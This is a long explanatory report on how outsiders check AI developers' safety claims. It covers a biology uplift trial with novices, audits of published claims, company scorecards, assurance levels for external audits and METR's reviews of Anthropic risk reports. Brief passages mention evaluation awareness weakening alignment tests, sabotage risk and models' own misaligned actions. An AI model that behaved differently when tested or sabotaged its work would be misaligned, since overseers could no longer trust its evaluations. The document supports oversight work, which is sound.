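If the developer of Model X claimed that attacks succeeded half as often as on its predecessor, readers would need to know the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the judge's error rates on both models. Without this information, the comparison is weak evidence that Model X is harder to attack. A single reproducible attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, even without these details.

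### From expert questions to novices in a laboratory

Comparing a model's benchmark score with experts' scores shows how the model performs relative to people. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of expert-written questions about practical virology, and leading models have outperformed experts on biology benchmarks of this kind. Such results are a good reason for caution, but no novices take part in these tests, so they don't measure how much a model would help a novice.

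If Model X scores below experts, that is weak reassurance, because a novice might still gain a great deal from a model that performs worse than a specialist. Comparing the model's score with experts' would be more useful for a claim about helping experts, who know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not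 know which group had produced them. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked their answers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

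The finding of "no significant difference" does not distinguish between these possibilities. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how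 few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The claims the trial can support depend on how a developer defines its threshold. The raw counts give a difference of −1.4 percentage points on the main outcome, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7 points. If the threshold were a rise of 10 points, as in the earlier Model X example, the trial would support a claim that these models were below it under these conditions. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' success from 6.6%, the trial would not support that claim, because the interval includes a rise of 6.6 points. A developer that chose its threshold after seeing the data could pick the definition under which its models passed.

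The trial also shows why benchmark scores may overstate practical help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. But more practised users might have elicited more help from the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Within the trial, however, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

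Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but they tested only general-purpose models, without specialised biology tools. These were models available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, with GPT-5 becoming available partway through. For those models, GRADE reviewers would start at "high" and lower the rating for imprecision. For a model released in late 2026, they would lower it again for indirectness, since nobody in the trial used that model. The newer model's developer could reuse the trial's tasks and its estimate of how novices perform without AI, but to measure its own model's uplift it would have to recruit many more than 153 new novices.

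## How published claims fare when outsiders check the documents

Hong and colleagues reported their trial in enough detail for readers to see that it was too small to settle the question. Developers often report less about the tests behind their safety claims. Several researchers have tried to measure how much less by grading published documents without access to the companies' records. Some graded individual claims and others whole companies.

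### Claim-by-claim audits

Two audits of individual claims appear on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tested whether readers could validate claims about performance, safety and reliability using only the information that developers released with them. Chaudhury assessed 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

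The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the context in which the developer ran it. A hypothetical claim that "Model X refuses 94% of harmful requests, even under attack" could have all three. "Harmful requests" could mean a public test set or a list the developer wrote. "Under attack" doesn't specify how many attempts each attacker had or who judged the answers. Even with those details, readers couldn't check the figure if the prompts were secret or the developer had withdrawn the version it tested. Clearer wording and a fuller description would take the developer little effort and would rarely help an attacker, so some unverifiable claims could probably be made verifiable.

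Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. With 61 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the 21% figure is about 13% to 33%, and it would be wider if claims from the same document tend to share faults.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. The middle row of the table was calculated by subtracting the two published figures from the total.

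| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the least support. This fits Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument that the most consequential claims have the weakest public evidence, although safety claims may also be harder to support than reports of a model's accuracy. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. That is almost exactly the interval for 412 independent claims, but the claims came from 92 documents. The real uncertainty is larger because a developer that leaves out the details of one test will probably leave them out of the next.

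The two audits' figures, 21% and 38%, do not establish what share of claims are sound, either individually or as a range. Chaudhury studied developers' disclosures about their foundation models (large general-purpose models), while Mahule's sample included reports by outside testers. The audits also used different standards, verifiability and support. A quiz score is verifiable if anyone can reproduce it, even if the quiz is irrelevant to the danger, and a study can support a claim well even if no outsider can rerun it.

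The percentages also depend on how the auditor counts. Suppose a system card contains a table of 20 reproducible test scores and one unsupported statement that the model is safe to release. An auditor who counts each score as a claim would find 95% of the claims verifiable, while one who counts the table as a single claim would find 50%. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the unsupported statement is the one that matters. Neither audit measures how many claims are false, since an unverifiable claim may be true.

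Navaie, who proposed the ECAISA code, counted independent checks in research papers instead. In his pilot of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie argues that even the upper end shows that independent verification is not common. But he coded all the papers himself, and the interval doesn't account for any coding errors. His registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and a second coder.

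His measure may also be too strict for new work, because authors can't cite a replication that nobody has done yet. A fairer test would look for checks published in the years after each paper. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or the remaining risk in substance, so most authors were open about uncertainty even though nobody else had tested their main result.

### Results without an explanation

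A developer can report its tests accurately and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about companies' safety practices, looked for this problem in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies published results that often suggested high ability, then concluded without explaining why that their models were not too dangerous. He gave three examples from the biology tests.

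| Model | Developer's verdict | Published results | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | Near the maximum on one test, and equal to or better than experts on three others | Why these scores fell short of the threshold |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Does not consistently or completely help with key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How the scores compared with people's |
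| Anthropic's Sonnet 4 | Below the thresholds of concern | Scores on various tests | Which tests decided the verdict |

Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, a model it thought might be dangerous. Stein-Perlman observed that a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. He found the same gap in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI didn't state what score would have indicated a dangerous ability.

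Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies had elicited too little of their models' ability. Meta had used some cybersecurity tests to rule out dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He accepted that the model wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was true but its argument was faulty. Google DeepMind recalculated its result on a test of AI research to allow several attempts, which raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72. These examples show how large the effect can be but not how common it is, because Stein-Perlman chose them for being striking. He wrote that there was too little public information for a systematic analysis.

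A reader replied that high thresholds were defensible, because tests leave out long tasks and learning over time and so exaggerate a model's practical usefulness. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which included o3 and Opus 4, later gave this view some support, although it was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. But Stein-Perlman objected to the lack of explanation, and a company relying on this argument could have made it in its report. He asked companies to publish their results, how they interpreted them and what would change their minds, and thought this "should be easy".

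Later system cards only partly address his objections. The GPT-Rosalind-6 card shows which score on the biology knowledge test would have changed the outcome, but OpenAI still needs to justify that cutoff in terms of what novices could do. OpenAI has also stopped claiming that its strongest models are below the High threshold in biology, so it now has to show that its safeguards work rather than explain why expert-level scores are harmless.

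Anthropic's 2026 decision on Mythos 5.2 and CB-2 had no publicly known cut-off, and it drew the same objection Stein-Perlman had made a year earlier. The summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, but recommends that it replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. On this evidence, Anthropic has done more work on elicitation than on explaining its verdicts.

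Longer documents won't necessarily help. *Model Cards*, a Free Systems project comparing the cards of 28 models, lists GPT-6 Astra's at 28,000 words. Meeting Stein-Perlman's main request would take only a sentence or two per threshold.

### Scorecards for companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an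 F, averaged them within each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 (C+), and Mistral scored lowest, at 0.33 (F). No company scored higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, collected information themselves on the six that did not, and invited companies to clarify their practices. An October 2026 article in Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, still describes this third edition as the current one.

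The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a decline in transparency, but they had also changed the indicators, made several harder to satisfy and added four companies. The new companies averaged 21.5. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop. Tougher indicators may explain some of the rest. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

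Other grading work has focused on safety frameworks. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading these frameworks from A to F, at a time when only four companies had published one. Their seven criteria, which have 21 indicators between them, include whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can scrutinise it. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. Their table of grades is only an illustration, and they did not apply the rubric to real companies.

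Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that many of the criteria were hard to measure objectively and that graders might struggle to tell six levels apart. A grader needs a view on how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work to judge whether a framework would keep risks acceptable, and two competent people could disagree about both.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, used narrower questions that a grader can answer from the text. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if its coverage is moderate with important gaps, and 100%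 if its coverage is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median leaves out companies that had promised a framework but never published one. Stelling and colleagues name six, and counting each as zero would lower the median to about 14%.

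Five companies appear in all three scorecards. The table gives the transparency index's grouping because the differences within its middle group matter less here.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | Stelling and colleagues, safety framework | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | Middle group |
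| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | Middle group |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | Bottom group |

The two framework columns rank the companies in nearly the same order but give very different impressions, since 34% would be a clear fail in most schools and a B- is respectable. Stelling and colleagues compared the companies with what they consider standard in industries that have managed serious hazards for decades, a benchmark they call aspirational. The institute's reviewers used their own judgement of absolute standards. The reviewers also saw newer documents, since Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

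The three scorecards rank companies in a similar order, with Anthropic near the top, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement provides less confirmation than three separate investigations would. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and received SaferAI's underlying evidence, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. The institute also drew on AI Lab Watch's records of safety research.

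The ranking of Google DeepMind and Meta depends on what is being graded. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework one point higher because it describes threats and monitoring in more detail and relies less on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a broader range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A framework score is suited to checking what a company has promised, but checking what it has done requires a broader measure.

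### Good documents and strong evidence

A company that discloses more about its model does not necessarily have better evidence that the model is safe. IBM scored 95 because it disclosed nearly everything Wan and colleagues asked about, including facts about training data and energy use that have little to do with dangerous abilities, so the score does not show that IBM has better evidence of safety than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers, but Wan and colleagues found OpenAI and Meta the least transparent of the six companies they had scored in all three years.

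Clear documents show what a developer claims and what it tested. In their procedure, Salaudeen and colleagues then ask whether the test supports the claim, which depends on the quality of the study. A developer could perfectly describe a test that was too easy for the model to recognise or too small to detect a rare failure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. A company gets credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for promising an outside audit even if it picks an unqualified auditor.

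The opposite mistake is to treat a poor document as proof of poor practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, because companies decide what to disclose. It could not assess, for example, how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on eight release documents from four developers, adds that the evidence most critical to a decision may stay inside the company. A low grade for documentation means that readers have little reason to rely on a claim, but the claim may still be true.

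Wan and colleagues found weaknesses that affect both evidence grades and disclosure. Developers tested their flagship models extensively, but they often gave too little detail for anyone else to reproduce the results, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a high score on a refusal test could mean that the model had learned the test's own prompts. A reader would have good reason to lower the evidence grade, even if the developer had described everything else clearly.

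Outside checkers also find that some documents are missing. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looked for the summaries of training data that EU law requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39 summaries, scored 38 of them and believed another 20 were missing. The average quality of published documents can look acceptable even when a third of the companies' models have none.

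### Do the graders agree?

A grade is more useful if another competent grader would have given the same one. A second coder rescored part of Navaie's audit of eight papers and mostly agreed with the first, but only one person coded Navaie's pilot count of independent checks. Stelling and colleagues divided the initial scoring between two researchers, then had two more review every score for consistency, and revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This kind of review catches oversights, but it doesn't measure how often researchers scoring separately would agree, because the reviewers had already seen the scores and the reasons for them.

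SaferAI's main reply to the charge of subjectivity is that readers can inspect its work. It published a score, the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. This is particularly valuable in the case of the Emirati company G42, which SaferAI ranked third after helping to write its framework, because a sceptical reader can check G42's scores for favouritism. Wan and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but they had finalised all their scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

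The Future of Life Institute publishes only the average of its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. If three reviewers gave a company an A, a C and an F, the average would be 2.0, the same as if all three had given it a C. Readers need to know which happened, because a C is much less informative when reviewers disagree widely. The institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

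Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Assuming four reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had each raised one grade from B- to B. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, in fifth and sixth place, were 0.01 points apart. The gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral is far less likely to depend on who the reviewers were.

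The institute says it sets no fixed weights so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical, and it admits that this makes grades less consistent. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could oppose a prohibition and still have excellent evidence for its safety claims, so the risk assessment grade is a better guide to that evidence than the overall grade.

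### Surveys and self-reporting

Graders depend on companies for information that nobody else has. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the other four companies did not. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that answers can also provide facts that raise its grades on other indicators. The five that answered ranked in the top five. That doesn't prove the survey helped them, since companies with more to report have more reason to reply.

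The institute can't verify companies' answers, which it calls a significant limitation. But in 2026 it began asking them to describe their financial and governance ties with each outside evaluator, so that reviewers could tell an independent test from one run by a business partner.

The transparency index has the same weakness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The three highest scorers all wrote their own reports, and none of the three lowest did. Wan and colleagues infer that scores depend considerably on a company's effort. A company with little to hide may also be more willing to write a report, so effort may not explain the whole difference in scores.

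Self-reporting benefits the public by making more information available. In 2024, the companies' reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, including how much computing power they had used for training. Much of this would probably have stayed private without the index. But part of the rise in scores from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 came from the switch to self-reporting, because graders had previously used only what companies had already made public.

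For the six companies without their own reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues used AI agents to look for information they might have missed, and reviewed everything the agents found by hand. This makes it less likely that a company lost points because its disclosure was hard to find, but it can't recover information the company never published.

### Writing to the rubric

Companies that know the criteria can write documents to satisfy them. This is partly the purpose of a transparency index, since a company that discloses its energy use to gain a point has still disclosed it. But companies may choose the easiest points. Wan and colleagues responded in 2025 by making several indicators stricter, to require information that readers could use. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of that year's index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies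 want to avoid a bad score but have little incentive to earn an outstanding one.

Gaming is a more serious problem for framework ratings, because it is easier to make a promise than a disclosure. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 51% by adopting the best provision that any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion. They present this as proof that better frameworks are feasible, but it also means that a company at the median could almost triple its score by copying its rivals' wording, without running any extra tests.

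Stelling and colleagues recognise that ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. They reply that a specific promise gives outsiders something to check, unlike a vague one, and makes any later weakening visible. Both points are sound, but they help only if someone checks. Readers could notice that Grok 4 had no model card because model cards are public, but nobody outside xAI could have noticed if the company had broken a promise about its internal security.

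Alaga and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2024. They suggested that outside experts could grade frameworks in a survey, or in a Delphi study, in which the experts discuss their reasons and may then revise their grades. Either method could reduce errors of judgement, but the graders would still see only the public text. They also suggested a third-party audit. The auditor would have access to confidential information and key staff, and could compare what the company had written with what it did.

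## External audits and levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for checks in which an outside party uses non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. In January 2026 they wrote that audits as deep as they proposed did not yet exist, though they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of the most basic kind.

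### From claim to conclusion

Suppose the developer of Model X hires an auditor to check its trial, in which 18 of 200 novices succeeded with the model and 14 of 200 without it. The developer claims that the model is below its threshold of a 10-percentage-point rise in the success rate.

The auditor first fixes the claim and the criteria in writing. The claim must specify the model version and the safeguards in place, and the criteria must specify what evidence would be enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register these choices before they see any results. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

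The auditor then asks for the study plan, the participants' records, logs of the model version they used and a list of any other trials. These documents may not be enough. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors can do no more with a million documents than with none, and that they mainly need access to people. If the developer refuses a request without adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer.

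Once the auditor has the records, it tests a sample or repeats the analysis. Recalculating the 2-point difference takes minutes, but the records may be wrong. Suppose the auditor checks the records of 60 randomly chosen participants, out of 400, against the original laboratory samples and finds no errors. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 20 of the 400 records are wrong. But if the developer had recorded 20 successes with Model X as failures, the true difference would be 12 points, above the threshold. A sample of 60 is therefore too small for this claim, and the auditor would do better to check all 182 recorded failures in the group that used the model.

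A sample also contains only records that the auditor knows about. To find a trial that the developer left out, the auditor could look for payments to other participants or unexplained use of the model.

The auditor's final report should state its conclusion, the scope, any exclusions, the level of assurance, the reasoning and recommendations. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor keeps a record of the changes the developer requested. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding, for example if the developer retrains Model X or loosens a filter.

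### Tests, methods and decisions

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's members use outside assessors. Developers may hire them to supply missing expertise, to test a model with their own methods, or to confirm the developer's assessment. To confirm it, assessors may rerun a test, review its method, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the conclusion. The paper excludes broader auditing, which Brundage and colleagues extend to the company's decisions.

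| Check | What the assessor does for Model X | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Reruns the biology quiz with the same prompts and scoring | Errors in running the test, or scores that depend on small changes in wording | A quiz that measures the wrong ability |
| Reviewing a method | Examines the design of the novice trial | A stand-in task that leaves out a crucial step | Mistakes made while running the trial |
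| Reviewing the argument | Traces the steps from the trial to "below threshold" | Unstated assumptions and weak inferences | False or missing records |
| Auditing a decision | Reads the release records and interviews staff | Managers who skipped a required check | A danger that nobody tested for |

Assessors seldom repeat everything. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An auditor could rerun Model X's quiz cheaply, but repeating the trial would be expensive, so the auditor would probably review the trial's method and records instead.

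A company's decisions need a separate check because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might confirm that the public version of Model X is well protected while staff use a version without refusals. The company might change a filter the following week, or connect the model to tools that let it do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. It might also store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards.

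Some early evidence suggests that assessors can examine results and processes together. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed interview questions, a scoring matrix and a report template for this purpose. They tried these tools on a company's document-tagging system and a public agency's system for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. The method uncovered problems specific to each system, but neither organisation was a frontier developer with dangerous capabilities to assess.

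### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, they mainly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together. They then report only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary annual audit, they also test records and controls and get confirmation from outsiders. They can then give a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly stated.

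If a company reports $10 million in a bank account, an accountant giving limited assurance might ask the finance director about it and compare the figure with last year's. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also ask the bank to confirm the balance. Similarly, limited assurance for Model X might involve asking the developer how many trials it ran, while reasonable assurance would also involve checking the answer against laboratory and payment records.

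Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less than that. They add that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. An AI auditor that reports "no evidence of danger" invites the same misunderstanding unless it also states how thoroughly it searched.

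### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how thorough an audit was. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; any concealment |
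| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
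| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers did not know about |

The levels rate confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards were poor.

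At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on attestations, which are formal statements by the company that a fact is true. The auditor could report that nothing in the Model X trial records contradicted the claim, while accepting the company's word that it had run no other trials. Some professional standards would not count such work as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor bases its conclusion mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. Both levels can expose errors and carelessness, but only the two higher levels are designed to detect deliberate deception by the company.

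Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They reason that evaluators had already carried out pilots at this level, and that even a limited outside check is more informative than self-assessment alone. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, because a mistake about the most capable systems could do more harm and justifies a more expensive check. This group could, for example, include any company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year.

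They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and some of the technology it needs does not exist yet.

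Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Several of the writers work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies, and would benefit from greater demand for audits. The costs and dates therefore warrant some caution, but readers can judge the distinctions between the levels for themselves.

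### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out its arguments about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company says it aims to have independent outsiders review these reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

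The earliest of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Brundage and colleagues consider one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows in detail how a reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject the evidence for it.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially chose an answer other than the lowest. After contacting them, Anthropic reported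 that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR disputed how much this survey could show. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is far from a very low risk. Anthropic had also given the survey a title that revealed its purpose, asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", and followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Because of its own experiments, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. It recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

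METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI progress could accelerate dramatically before full automation, for instance if models ran every experiment and people only set the direction.

METR used unpublished material to find another error, which a reader of the published report could not have discovered. According to the summary of its original review (METR, 2026), one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the passage and prepared an updated review without that objection.

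METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The public use may justify later confidence in the conclusion, but it could not have justified releasing the model because it came after the release.

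Similarly, in an earlier review of the same model in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe arising from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages it had removed from the public version. In its full review, METR (2026) assessed the removals by their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between company and public interests, and whether the missing text was material to the argument. The public cannot read these passages but can learn whether an outside reviewer thought Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them.

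These reviews also had limits. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees and did not review the sections on biological and chemical weapons. It began the automation review on March 6 and delivered the final versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it did not do so or redact anything. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive material but not block publication.

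Outside review remains largely voluntary. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) reports that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 risk report and says he thinks it should request one next time.

### Internal audit departments

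A company can also check itself through an internal audit department, which examines its risk management and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same arrangement for AI developers. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan for the board to approve, and staff or outside specialists would carry out the audits.

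The department could examine models, the systems around them, or the company's governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay current longer because reporting lines and release procedures change slowly. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head working with outside specialists, so that the company can share its most sensitive material with fewer people.

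Choosing how often to audit would be difficult. They cite an interval of about 110 days between major model releases, so three models could appear between annual audits. More frequent audits would stay current but take more of the safety team's time. They suggest auditing different parts of the company at different intervals.

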